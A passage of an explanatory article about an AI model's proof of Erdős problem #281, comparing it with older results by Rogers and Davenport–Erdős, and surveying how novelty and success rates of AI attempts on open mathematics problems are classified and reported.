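Repeating this for each prime that divides D turns every class into 0 (mod n_i). No step increases the covered density, so the theorem follows.

With the classes 0 (mod 4) and 1 (mod 6), the steps look like this:

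| Step | Classes | Remainders covered |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 (mod 4), 1 (mod 6) | 0, 1, 4, 7, 8 |
| Move to 0 at the prime 2 | 0 (mod 4), 4 (mod 6) | 0, 4, 8, 10 |
| Move to 0 at the prime 3 | 0 (mod 4), 0 (mod 6) | 0, 4, 6, 8 |

The gain comes in the middle row of the first table. The classes in that row cover 4, 1 and 7 at the start, but only 4 and 10 after the first move, because one class then lies inside the other. The second move only replaces 10 with 6.

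Tao remarked that the method of compressions also proves Rogers' theorem. In combinatorics, a compression pushes a set towards a standard shape one direction at a time while controlling some quantity. Similarly, each step here deals with one prime.

### Where the argument stops working

The proof relies on the classes becoming nested, and in other number systems they may not. The smallest example is the set of pairs of bits 00, 01, 10 and 11, where you add each bit separately and 1 + 1 = 0. It has three subgroups with two elements:

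{00, 01}, {00, 10}, {00, 11}.

Together they cover all four elements. Adding 01 to each element of the second set turns it into {01, 11}, and the three sets then cover only 00, 01 and 11. The sets that all contain 00 therefore cover more than a shifted version does, which is the opposite of Rogers' theorem.

After the shift, any two of the three sets still have an element in common, but no element belongs to all three. This can't happen with congruence classes of integers, because if every two of them overlap, the Chinese remainder theorem gives an integer in all of them.

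Kucheriaviy (2026), in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*, determines which finite commutative rings satisfy an analogue of Rogers' theorem. A ring is a system with addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its ideals play the role of the multiples of n in the integers, and shifted ideals play the role of congruence classes. The analogue holds for all lists of ideals exactly when the ring splits into local rings (rings with only one maximal ideal) whose ideals are nested. The integers mod D split this way into the integers modulo prime powers, and the proof used exactly this property.

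For infinite rings, Kucheriaviy considers orders, which are rings of algebraic integers that span a number field over the rational numbers but may not contain all of its algebraic integers. An order satisfies the analogue for all finite lists of nonzero ideals if and only if it is a Dedekind domain, in which nonzero ideals factor uniquely into prime ideals. The Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi with a and b integers, form a Dedekind domain and so satisfy the analogue.

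The numbers a + 2bi don't. Three of the ideals in this ring are the multiples of 2, the multiples of 2i, and the ideal generated by 2 + 2i and 4. (The first two are different because i isn't in the ring.) Together they cover all the numbers with even a, which make up half the ring. But if you add 2 to every member of the second ideal, the three sets cover only 3/8 of the ring and miss 2i, among other numbers. Within the numbers with even a, the ideals form the same pattern as the three pairs of bits.

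A failure always needs at least three ideals, since two shifted ideals overlap in at most a shifted copy of their intersection. Kucheriaviy shows that three are enough, so testing lists of three ideals decides whether one of these rings has the property.

### How the two proofs compare

The older proof is far shorter than the model's if you assume the two theorems. With the theorems' proofs included, both fit on a page or two, but the older one needs less background. It uses unique factorisation, the Chinese remainder theorem and a simple probability distribution, while the model's proof uses Haar measure, Birkhoff's theorem and compactness.

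Density behaves badly when you remove infinitely many residue classes, so both proofs work with a better-behaved probability and then convert the result back to density. That conversion is the hard step in both. The model's proof shifts the uncovered set, so it ends up with a choice of residues that can't be specified in advance. The proof of the Davenport–Erdős theorem averages over initial stretches of the integers and keeps every residue at zero throughout.

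The older route proves a stronger theorem because it uses the hypothesis of #281 only for the zero choice. If the multiples of the moduli have density 1, then every residue choice leaves an uncovered set of density 0, and the convergence is uniform. Number theorists call such a list of moduli a Behrend sequence. Assuming density 0 for some other choice would not be enough, because with the powers of 4 as moduli, another choice leaves density 0 but the conclusion of #281 fails. The ergodic proof needs the hypothesis for more than the zero choice, since its contradiction comes from the shifted choice.

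Rogers' theorem also makes it much easier to find k for a given list of moduli. You need only one density per stage, that of the integers not divisible by any of the moduli so far. In the earlier example, where the moduli are all the integers from 2 upwards, this replaces about 6.2 billion checks at stage 12 with one.

The ergodic route is more general in other ways because it doesn't require knowing which residue choice is worst. It still works if you remove several classes for each modulus, as Erdős did in the sieve problem that had blocked his work. A shift moves all the classes together without changing their number, and each position still has only finitely many possibilities, so the compactness argument also works.

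Rogers' theorem has no direct counterpart there, because two different classes mod n can't both be 0 (mod n). You could list each modulus twice and apply the theorem to the longer list, but this may give a poor bound. For the moduli 2, 4, 6 and so on, the bound is 1/2 at every stage, although two different classes mod 2 already cover every integer.

With Birkhoff's theorem, the model's proof needs only *lower* density 0 for every residue choice. For the zero choice alone, lower density 0 isn't enough. A counterexample uses blocks that run from just above N to N^(1+η). Filaseta and colleagues recall an early result of Erdős that the density of a block's multiples can be as small as you like if η is small enough and N is large enough.

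We can choose the blocks so that these densities are below 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. The zero choice then leaves more than two thirds of the integers uncovered at every stage. But at the end of a block, it has covered all but at most N of the first N^(1+η) integers. If N^η also grows without limit from block to block, the uncovered share of those integers tends to 0, so the final uncovered set has lower density 0, but the conclusion of #281 fails.

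The older proof is better if you only want the answer to #281, since you can check it with less background and it assumes less about the moduli. But the model's method is more useful for sieves that remove several classes at once.

### Why nobody had made the connection

Before KoishiChan's post, Tao had suggested that the problem was still open because Erdős and Graham wouldn't instinctively reach for the ergodic theorem or the maximal inequality. In his view, their deep knowledge of covering congruences, which looked relevant but weren't what the problem needed, could have made it seem harder than it was. The older proof makes this explanation less convincing, because Erdős himself had proved half of it 44 years before the problem appeared and seems to have lacked the other half.

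Rogers never published his theorem separately. It appears on pages 242 to 244 of *Sequences*, with a footnote that describes it as unpublished and credits a private communication from him. In a blog post on 19 January 2026, Tao wrote that he had found only three citations of the theorem, in papers from 1996, 2007 and 2008, and that it didn't seem to be available online. He thought this might explain why mathematicians rarely cite it and why it is unfamiliar to AI tools. He also noted that the book uses the theorem mainly to simplify the proof of another theorem of Erdős.

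Simpson's rediscovery did little to spread the result. According to Kucheriaviy, Simpson's equivalent statement is a lemma in a 1986 paper on exact coverings, which are systems of classes that cover every integer exactly once. A reader looking for the residue choice that covers the least would have had little reason to read that paper.

A well-known paper by Filaseta and colleagues shows how easy Rogers' theorem was to miss. Their 2005 preprint left open a question that is the theorem in another form, since a shift turns equal residues into zeros. In the later version, they replaced the question with a statement of the theorem, gave the page numbers in *Sequences* and thanked Gérald Tenenbaum for telling them about it. Their main results didn't depend on the theorem, because those results concern the residue choices that cover the most, for which no simple description like "all zeros" is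 available.

Tao wrote to Tenenbaum about #281 in January 2026. Tenenbaum, who had known Rogers' theorem for at least two decades, suspected that the problem's wording "has been altered in some way", presumably because the version on Bloom's site seemed too easy for Erdős to have asked. Tao was less sure that this explanation was needed. He pointed out that five highly regarded experts hadn't known Rogers' theorem when they wrote the covering paper, and that he hadn't known it himself until KoishiChan found it. So he thought it possible that Erdős didn't recall the theorem when he and Graham compiled their long list of questions.

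The 1980 monograph that contains #281 also asks which choice of residues covers the least, a question that Filaseta and colleagues repeated in 2005. Erdős and Graham would hardly have asked it if either had remembered that the answer was in *Sequences*, which supports Tao's view. Tenenbaum could still be right that the wording of #281 changed, but a change isn't needed to explain why Erdős thought the problem was open.

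## Was the problem open? How Tao classified the result

Bloom's site listed #281 as open when Somani gave it to GPT-5.2 Pro. Anyone who combined Rogers' theorem with the Davenport–Erdős theorem could have solved it long before, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had. Tao sorts AI solutions on his wiki by whether humans had already solved the problem, so he had to decide how to classify this one.

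### The wiki's two sections

Section 1 of the wiki lists AI solutions to previously open problems. Section 2 lists AI solutions to problems that turn out to have an earlier human solution. The sections don't rank proofs by quality, so even an elegant proof goes into Section 2 if someone finds an older one.

A place in Section 1 is therefore provisional. Entries move to Section 2 when somebody finds a relevant old paper, and there is rarely a reason to move them back. When Somani posted his proof, it was already unlikely to stay in Section 1 for long. Earlier that month, Tao had noted that in most previous cases of AI solving an Erdős problem, somebody later found a solution in the literature.

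Feng and colleagues call the classification of their results "at best, an upper bound on novelty". Their count of new solutions fell again after they made their paper public, and was four in the revision of 5 February 2026.

A few days before the proof of #281, Tao had also described a rougher scale, based on a trade-off he saw between how much of a solution came from AI and how difficult or novel the solution was. Solutions produced entirely by AI were at one end, and these were short and mostly followed a standard technique. AI improvements to existing solutions, such as turning a partial solution into a full one, came next, followed by long collaborations in which AI supplied key steps or calculations. Difficult research papers were at the other end, where people did most of the mathematics and used AI for code, numerical work, references or pictures.

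The proof of #281 is one of the short proofs that AI produced autonomously. It came from one prompt and uses ingredients that are standard in graduate courses. Tao had observed that for many solutions of this kind, the literature already contained a very similar result with a similar proof. The literature also more or less contained the result for #281, but with a different proof.

### What Tao praised

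Tao's first comment on the proof began "Very nice!" He was more impressed by "the avoidance of errors, such as making mistakes with interchanges of limits or quantifiers" than by the method. He called such mistakes the main pitfall of the problem and thought earlier language models would almost certainly have "fumbled these delicate issues".

Both kinds of mistake are easy to make here. DeepSeek's false statement about the final uncovered set interchanges limits, and confusing pointwise with uniform convergence would be a quantifier mistake.

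Tao then put the result in Section 1 and added, in brackets, "perhaps the most unambiguous instance of such, to date", where "such" refers to Section 1 results. He was commenting on how clearly #281 belonged there compared with the few other AI solutions that seemed to belong, not on how important it was. There may have been very few to compare it with, as one reader who looked at the wiki that week described Section 1 as mostly failed attempts, with a single complete proof.

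Problem #728 is an ambiguous case. Tao had called its solution a milestone, but with several reservations. The AI had needed some feedback on a first attempt. Erdős's wording allowed trivial solutions, so the AI had answered the question as the site's community reconstructed its intent. The result was new to the best of Tao's knowledge, although people had found similar results with similar proofs.

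None of these reservations seemed to apply to #281 on the day Tao wrote his comment. The model had needed no feedback, the wording looked clear, and nobody knew of an earlier solution. The last two points soon looked weaker, after KoishiChan pointed to the older theorems and Tenenbaum began to suspect that the wording had changed.

After following KoishiChan's references, Tao wrote that the result seemed to follow from a paper by Davenport and Erdős. He moved #281 to Section 2 "in the meantime", noting that the new proof was "still rather different from the literature proof".

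The Decoder quotes both "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" and "rather different" in one short report. Tao wrote the first phrase when he believed the problem had been open, and the second in the message in which he took the problem out of Section 1. A reader could easily think he still held his earlier view.

Tao's praise for the model's accuracy depends on the model having worked out the argument itself, because a copied proof would also get the limits right. The praise holds however the result is classified, since Davenport and Erdős's 1936 work doesn't affect whether the proof exchanges limits correctly.

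### How hard Tao thought it was

Before the older proof surfaced, Tao judged #281 to be "safely within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist", meaning someone who uses ergodic theory to study sets of integers, as Furstenberg did. Even this specialist would have to think about how to restate the problem in terms of ergodic theory. But the people who had looked at #281 seemed to be experts in covering congruences and in probabilistic combinatorics, which proves that objects exist by choosing them at random. Tao thought these were "not quite" the right qualifications.

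By this estimate, the work was mostly choosing the tool and translating the problem. If Somani's prompt contained only the problem, the model did both without a hint, which is more than a student does when solving an exercise at the end of a chapter on Birkhoff's theorem. The task should also suit a language model trained on textbooks from both fields, since it lacks the habits that might keep a specialist in covering congruences from thinking of ergodic theory for years.

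The older proof means that a second kind of expert could have solved the problem even faster. Rogers' theorem and the Davenport–Erdős theorem together answer #281 in a few lines. Tenenbaum had known Rogers' theorem since 2007 at the latest, but perhaps nobody had asked him about the problem.

The problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty. Okonkwo's headline calls #281 a 45-year conjecture, counting from the year Erdős and Graham published the question. The Decoder cites a warning on Tao's wiki that many of the easier Erdős problems have never been seriously studied. If one of them goes unsolved for 50 years, the most likely reason is that hardly anyone tried. The wiki's rule of thumb is that a problem probably belongs to this group if Erdős stated it only once and there is little sign of follow-up work.

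Tao's remark implies that some people had looked at #281. There is no record of how long they spent on it, and a brief attempt would tell us little about how hard the problem was.

### What "open" means on the website

A problem's status on Bloom's site depends on which solutions Bloom and his contributors know about. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because somebody rediscovered or verified the solution. A problem can therefore be marked "solved" without any new mathematics, as #281 could have been if KoishiChan had written the same post a year earlier.

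Feng and colleagues think the problems their agent resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. In their experience, new results by human mathematicians very rarely turn out to be in the literature already. They suggest this happens so often with AI solutions to Erdős problems because the solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had written them. Even where no earlier solution has surfaced, they consider it plausible that someone had one years ago and didn't think it worth publishing.

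There's also a selection effect. A model given hundreds of open problems will mostly solve the easiest ones, which are also the ones an older theorem is most likely to cover, perhaps in a paper on another subject. You'd therefore expect a high rate of rediscovery even from a model that never copies anything.

The best-known embarrassment before #281 came in October 2025, when OpenAI announced GPT-5's results on ten "open" problems. All ten already had published solutions, which GPT-5 had found in the literature.

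The later cases are less clear-cut, because "already in the literature" can mean several things:

| Case | What the AI produced | What was already in print |
|---|---|---|
| Ten problems, October 2025 | References to papers | Solutions to all ten |
| #333, December 2025 | A proof | A 1977 theorem of Erdős and Newman that implies the answer |
| #728, January 2026 | A proof | A 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance whose methods also solve it |
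| #397, January 2026 | A counterexample | Essentially the same problem, in a 2012 olympiad selection test |
| #281, January 2026 | A proof | Two theorems, from 1936 and 1966, that together imply the answer |

For the ten October problems, nothing was left to prove. #333 had a small gap, because the 1977 theorem is about finite sets and the question is about infinite ones. Erdős and Newman had mentioned a familiar process for getting from one to the other, but didn't describe it in detail. It's odd that Erdős asked the question, since Feng and colleagues note that his own paper predates it. He seems to have done the same with #281, except that there he was missing Rogers' half of the argument.

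Feng and colleagues also mention #1026, whose AI solution looked new when it was announced but turned out to be redundant. They report that the correction on #333 came from their own team, through a post by KoishiChan. The older proof of #281 appeared under the same user name three weeks later.

In both cases the literature search succeeded soon after somebody posted a proof. One reader joked that the best way to find an old solution to an open problem is to post a new one, and there's some sense in this. People learn from a posted proof that the problem is easier than they thought and what the answer is, so they know what kind of theorem to look for. They also have a claim to try to refute.

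### New method or new result

The AI solution to Problem #728 uses methods very similar to those in Pomerance's paper, and Pomerance later wrote a short note showing that his methods solve the problem too. But according to Tao, the AI solution was the first to address #728 explicitly. Problem #281 is nearly the opposite case, because the older theorems already implied the result but the model used a different method.

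If originality means establishing something that wasn't known, #728 has the better claim, though partly because Erdős had stated the problem badly and nobody had settled on a sensible version. #281 is the more original of the two if it means finding a different argument. Tao's two sections separate results only by whether somebody had already solved the problem, so he noted #281's different argument in brackets.

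Feng and colleagues, by contrast, name #281 as one of four problems whose AI solutions turned out to be redundant with the literature, along with #1026, #397 and #333. A footnote adds that the AI proof of #281 is distinct from the older one. Their table of all novel autonomous results by language models includes #281 but not the other three. These classifications are consistent because "redundant" describes the theorem and "novel" describes the proof.

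The same table includes #652, which DeepMind's agent solved by an immediate reduction to published results. So a solution can follow directly from the literature and still count as an autonomous resolution, if the AI was the first to see that it follows. By this standard, if GPT-5.2 Pro had itself combined Rogers' theorem with the Davenport–Erdős theorem, that would have counted as a new solution to #281, though a less original one than the proof it gave.

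The best argument for calling the model's proof a solution to an open problem is that nobody has produced a text from before January 2026 that answers #281. The two theorems were in print, but no one had published a proof combining them, and KoishiChan did so only after Somani's post. On the available evidence, the model's proof is the first complete proof of #281 that anyone wrote down. It also works for some sieves that the proof from the two theorems can't handle.

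Mathematicians have good reasons not to count in this way, though. Published theorems have many consequences that nobody has written out, and a result that takes three lines to derive from two of them is normally treated as known, or at least as not worth a paper. If Somani had submitted the proof to a journal and Tenenbaum had refereed it, Tenenbaum would probably have replied that the theorem is an easy corollary of results in *Sequences*, even though no one had stated it before. Any case for publication would then have depended on the method.

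The result is probably best described as a new proof of an easy consequence that everyone had missed, which is close to Tao's final position. "Rediscovery" also isn't quite right, since it suggests that someone had already found the answer. The result is a good deal less than the headlines claimed, but more than what happened with the ten problems of October, which some readers cited as if #281 were the same kind of case.

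### Could the model have seen the proof?

On a more sceptical reading, we can't infer anything about the model's ability from #281, because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training data. It may include both older theorems, and perhaps an unknown thesis or set of lecture notes containing the ergodic proof. The Decoder also says that earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer.

Feng and colleagues raise this worry about all of their agent's independent rediscoveries. In the case of #1089, the agent never opened the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but it repeatedly mentioned a sequel with almost the same authors and title in its reasoning log. Feng and colleagues class the solution as an independent rediscovery because it fits their definition, but they also call it "a very likely case" of subconscious plagiarism.

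They at least had full access to the log. For #659, they used it to confirm that the agent had not looked at a 2014 blog post with essentially the same result. For a strengthened version of #75, they couldn't tell from the log whether the proof was a rediscovery or a copy. Outsiders have less evidence for #281, since OpenAI doesn't show users its models' raw reasoning.

The source of an idea can also be the problem's own discussion thread rather than an old paper. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to #205, for instance, resembles a heuristic argument that van Doorn had posted in that problem's thread. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the AI solutions to #205, #401, #728 and #729 and co-authored the DeepMind paper, stresses that all four closely follow earlier human arguments.

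It helps to separate the things that a model might have seen, because they matter to very different degrees:

| Possible source in the training data | Evidence for #281 |
|---|---|
| A proof of #281 by the same method | Nobody has found one |
| The theorems of 1936 and 1966 | Possibly seen, but the model's proof uses neither |
| A similar method applied to related problems | Papers on B-free sets use similar spaces and Haar measure |
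| The general tools, such as Birkhoff's theorem | In many textbooks, so almost certainly seen |

An earlier proof of #281 by the same ergodic method would do the most damage to the claim that the result is new, and it's impossible to rule out. But people searched for earlier solutions thoroughly enough to find Rogers' obscure theorem, and they didn't find an ergodic proof. DeepSeek's failure is also weak evidence against one, because a second model might well have learned a complete proof if it were easy to find on the web. However, DeepSeek's model differs from OpenAI's in more than its training data.

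The two older theorems are a smaller worry. If the model had learned Rogers' theorem and connected it with the problem, it could have given a far shorter proof without Haar measure or a shift. Tao suspected that AI tools hadn't learned the theorem. You could test this by asking GPT-5.2 Pro, with web access off, which residue choice leaves the most integers uncovered. A correct answer wouldn't show that the model had used the theorem in its proof of #281, and the text of the proof suggests it didn't.

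The related papers are more interesting because a model that had read *Dynamics of B-free sets*, for example, would have a good reason to connect sieves with ergodic theory. It would still have to work out what the hypothesis implies for *every* residue choice, see that a shift turns one choice into another, and take the limits in the right order.

A human mathematician who came to #281 after reading papers about B-free sets would be in the same position, and few people would call the result a copy. But readers would expect a human to mention those papers if the idea came from them. The model may not be able to identify where an idea came from, so readers can't tell whether it was borrowed. This problem of credit remains even if the proof is original in every way that matters for judging the model's ability.

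Feng and colleagues argue that humans should always author mathematics papers because only a person can take responsibility for correct attribution. On this view, it was up to Somani to make sure that "no prior solutions found" was true. He had said what he knew publicly, where experts could correct him. That worked well for #281, but it relied on volunteers being willing to search and one of them knowing where to look.

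The sceptical reading goes too far if it treats #281 as no evidence of ability at all. The differences between the two proofs are good evidence that the model didn't copy the older one, but weaker evidence that it didn't copy anything else. Someone already convinced that language models can only repeat their training data could reasonably have remained unconvinced in January 2026.

That position became much harder to defend within a few months. Castelvecchi quotes Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, recalling that a year earlier people thought there might be a "fundamental obstruction" keeping language models from going beyond their training data. By May 2026, mathematicians saw signs of original thought in the solution to #1196, which made surprising connections between fields.

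The disproof of the unit distance conjecture that same month is stronger evidence. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, as Quanta Magazine explains, and nobody had successfully applied the relevant tools from algebraic number theory to it. A model could therefore hardly have picked up the disproof from the literature. Bloom and three other mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Copying is harder to rule out for #281, because the right answer had been implicit in a textbook since 1966.

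## Counting the failures: how often such attempts succeed

The proof of #281 shows that GPT-5.2 Pro can solve a problem of this kind, but not how often it does. On 17 January, Tao (2026) argued that people have little reason to announce that a model got nowhere with an open problem, and that when they do, the news is less likely to go viral. Public reports are therefore heavily skewed towards successes. He recommended a new database that also records failures, and inferred from it that the true success rate on Erdős problems was about "a percentage point or two".

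Tao's warning was about the announcements as a whole, and his post doesn't mention #281. A reader could easily mistake the warning for a comment on Somani's result, because The Decoder covered the proof and the database in the same short article.

### The database

The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili had the idea for the database, which is a joint initiative with Mehmet Mars Seven. Its website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, documents attempts at Erdős problems and at open questions from MathOverflow. Most of the attempts are by GPT-5.2 Pro, the model Somani used. The site accepts outside contributions only if they were made with GPT-5.2, Gemini Deep Think, Claude Opus 4.5 or a comparable model. Any success rate taken from the database therefore describes the best public models of that winter.

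Reviewers from the community can give each attempt one of these labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| unreviewed | Nobody has reviewed the attempt |
| flagged | Nobody has reviewed it, but it deserves attention |
| incorrect | It contains a mistake or invalid reasoning |
| technicality | It answers the wording but not the intended problem |
| trivial | It follows immediately from known remarks or standard results |
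| partial | It makes some real progress but is far from a full solution |
| plausible | It looks promising but is incomplete or unverified |
| accepted | Somebody has verified it, and there is a citation |
| known | It reproduces a known result or counterexample |

An attempt can also have the status "solved", but the site warns that this means only that the model's output contains a claimed solution. The review labels are the only way to tell which of these attempts are proofs.

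The proof of #281 would be awkward to label, since "accepted" fits the proof and "known" fits the theorem. It counts as a success if the success rate measures how often the model writes a correct proof, but it should be left out if the rate measures how often the model proves something the literature didn't already imply.

The site's introduction gives neither the prompts nor the number of attempts. Tao's figure of "a percentage point or two" is his reading of the entries, and the introduction doesn't state it. The figure is too rough to show whether he counted cases like #281.

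### What 1% or 2% amounts to

Tao said that more than 600 Erdős problems were open at the time. One to two per cent of 600 is 6 to 12 problems, which he called an impressively large set of contributions, though overwhelmingly at the easy end.

Even with a low success rate, a user who tries enough problems is likely to get a solution. Suppose the model can solve 1.5% of the open problems, and somebody pastes in problems at random. After 46 problems, there is about an even chance of at least one success, since 0.985^46 is about 1/2. If every attempt took 41 minutes, like the one on #281, this would need about 31 hours of the model's time. With thousands of subscribers trying, you'd expect a steady flow of announced solutions even from a model that nearly always fails.

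The distortion from unreported failures is larger than it may seem. Say the model solves 9 of 600 problems and fails on 591, and that people announce every success. The rate that a reader would work out from the announcements depends on how many failures people also report:

| Failures reported | Failures the reader hears about | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 591 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 59 | 13% |
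| 1 in 50 | 12 | 43% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

Published research also overrepresents successes, because people mostly write papers about problems on which they made progress. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) looks at mathematics papers that made substantive use of AI and finds 717 records of named open problems in them. Of these, 103 (14%) are still open and another 93 are partly resolved. Given how papers are selected, these figures don't show that AI makes headway on six open problems out of seven.

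Unreported failures also make it hard to compare models. A model that solves 9 of 600 problems gets three times as many announcements as one that solves 3 of 60, although its success rate is 1.5% rather than 5%. If announcements double from one month to the next, the model may have improved, or twice as many people may have tried it.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the essay version of his congress lecture, lists other things that announcements often leave out: the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. One example is OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published on 1 August, which the company described as a selection of results. The blogger Willison (2026) noted that each result had cost less than $2,000 by OpenAI's account, but that the company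 had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. If OpenAI tried a hundred problems at that price to get these ten results, each result cost up to $20,000 on average.

### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

Feng and colleagues published their failures, and on Tao's advice they gave the figures a prominent place. Their agent, Aletheia, worked through the 700 open problems between 2 and 9 December 2025. The "success rate" depends on where in the process you stop:

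| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that its own checker passed as potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
| Answers that seemed new, at least for part of the problem | 5 | 0.7% |
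| Full solutions that seemed new | 2 | 0.3% |

The graders found 12 of the 212 answers ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Removing these left 200. Most of the first graders weren't experts in the relevant fields. They worked quickly, at the risk of some wrong decisions, and produced a shortlist of 27 answers for the specialists. At least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers were not on that shortlist, presumably because the graders could already see that these answers addressed the wrong question.

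These figures show why the database's warning about "solved" matters. Aletheia's checker is a serious attempt to filter out bad answers, but only 13 of the 200 gradable answers that passed it, or 6.5%, correctly solved the intended problem. Mathematicians also spent time on the other 187, which resolved none of the questions Erdős had asked. Feng and colleagues point out that claims about AI "accelerating science" usually leave out this time, along with the time spent searching the literature.

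Of the 13, two were full solutions (#652 and #1051), three solved one part of a problem, three were proofs that turned out to exist already, and five were cases where the agent found that somebody had published the answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13/700 isn't a rate of successful proofs, because it mixes solving with finding references and the 700 were "open" only in the website's loose sense. The true rate may be somewhat higher than the table suggests, because some of the 488 answers that the checker rejected may have been right, and the team didn't have enough people to grade them.

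Feng and colleagues estimated that none of the five new results would be worth a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. They liked #1051 best and called it "slightly non-trivial".

### Nine of 353 statements

In May 2026 a separate team at Google DeepMind announced that its agent had resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems" (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars per problem, as Quanta Magazine reports. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, so no one had to grade hundreds of doubtful answers by hand.

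However, the 353 were Lean statements, not problems. The team used all the Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's open library of conjectures written in Lean. Some problems appear there several times, split into parts or in stronger and weaker versions. Adamczewski and Bloom went through the nine resolved statements and found that they belonged to seven problems:

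| Problem | What the agent settled |
|---|---|
| #125, #152, #846 | The problem |
| #26 | More than the problem, by disproving a weaker version due to Tenenbaum |
| #741 | Two of the three possible readings of "density" |
| #12 | Two of its three parts |
| #138 | A variant that Erdős had also posed |

They count only the first four problems as unambiguously resolved. Dividing 4 by 353 would not give a success rate, because the 4 are problems and the 353 are statements.

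The cost is also unclear. If "a few hundred dollars" means $300 for every statement the agent tried, the whole run cost about $106,000, which is nearly $12,000 for each resolved statement and more than $26,000 for each of the four problems. If it refers only to the successful runs, the figure leaves out the money spent on the other 344 statements.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to avoid most of these difficulties. They fixed the list of problems in advance, gave every model the same budget, allowed no human help and reported every outcome.

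Bloom had long objected to using his website as a measure of AI progress, because its problems are uneven. In August 2026 he went through the 652 that were still open and picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting. He included a problem only if a solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The resulting benchmark has 68 conjectures covering 65 problems. One of the problems is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each.

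Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It could run programs and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two Erdős problems. It disproved #74, a conjecture about infinite graphs, for $218, and proved #126 for $247. In problem #126, you take a set of n positive integers, add every pair of different members, and collect the primes that divide the sums. For the set {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that the number of primes is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős later asked for a lower bound that grows faster. GPT-6 Astra's best proof gives a lower bound of a constant times √n, far more than he had asked for.

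GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none of the 68. With so few successes, small differences between models mean little. If the 68 are treated as a sample of similar problems, a model that can solve 4% of such problems would still solve none of the 68 about one time in sixteen.

The budget rule also affected the result. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. The model could therefore spend more than intended, and during the run it disproved #1, which Erdős had called perhaps his first serious problem. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of the disproof as $405, so they didn't count it. With a limit of $500, the score would have been 4.4% instead of 2.9%.

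Including the extra, less systematic attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. That is about $44,000 per solution, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run.

These extra attempts also show that the chance of success varied widely between problems, so a 3% success rate doesn't mean a 3% chance on each one. GPT-6 Astra resolved #74 and #126 in every attempt, while 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures produced no solutions. At 3% per attempt, those 172 attempts should have produced about five. Most problems were either well within the model's ability or well outside it, and another try made a difference on only a few.

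### Why the rates don't belong on one line

Two other tests from 2026 show that the figures of 1.9% from December, 2.5% from May and 3% from August are poor evidence of slow, steady progress.

The first is First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems whose solutions they have found but never posted online. Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems in its second batch, the referees passed a solution from at least one of four AI systems. The second is Adamczewski's *OEIS Open* (2026), which uses 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

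| Test | What the AI attempted | Budget | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 problems listed as open | One week with Aletheia | Experts accept an answer to the intended problem, old or new | 1.9% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 Lean statements | A few hundred dollars per problem | A Lean proof or disproof | 2.5% |
| First Proof, second batch | 10 problems with unpublished solutions | Tens to hundreds of dollars per problem | Referees pass at least one of four systems | 70% |
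| *OEIS Open* | 492 conjectures about sequences | Up to $50 each | A formal proof or disproof | 22% to 30% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 hard conjectures | Up to $300 each | A Lean proof or disproof | 0% to 3% |

The success rate depends most on the choice of problems. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of 100 conjectures from *OEIS Open*, with a budget of up to $200 per problem. The same model resolved none of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős, with $300 per problem. Many of the *OEIS Open* conjectures are of uncertain interest, and perhaps nobody had worked on them seriously, while most of Bloom's 68 Erdős problems have had decades of attention.

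The success rate also depends on the system. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the same 492 conjectures, while Google DeepMind's older system, AlphaProof Nexus, had resolved 9% at a similar cost. AlphaProof Nexus comes from the team that tried the 353 Erdős statements in May, so a better system might have done considerably better on those too.

Success rates also depend on what counts as success. In the table for the 700 problems, they range from 30% to 0.3% for a single run of a single agent. First Proof is lenient in that only one of four systems has to succeed, but strict in that its referees also judged exposition, novelty and citations. Lean checks correctness strictly and nothing else. It can understate a model's ability, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it.

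Success rates from different dates are also hard to compare because the pool of open problems changes. If a model solves 12 of 600 open problems and the website marks them as solved, the same model will probably score close to zero on the remaining 588. A later model that solves 2% of those must therefore be better, even though the rate is the same. The 3% in August came from problems that Bloom had chosen from the hard end of a list that people had already been trying to solve with AI for eight months, so it represents far more ability than the 1% or 2% that Tao saw in January.

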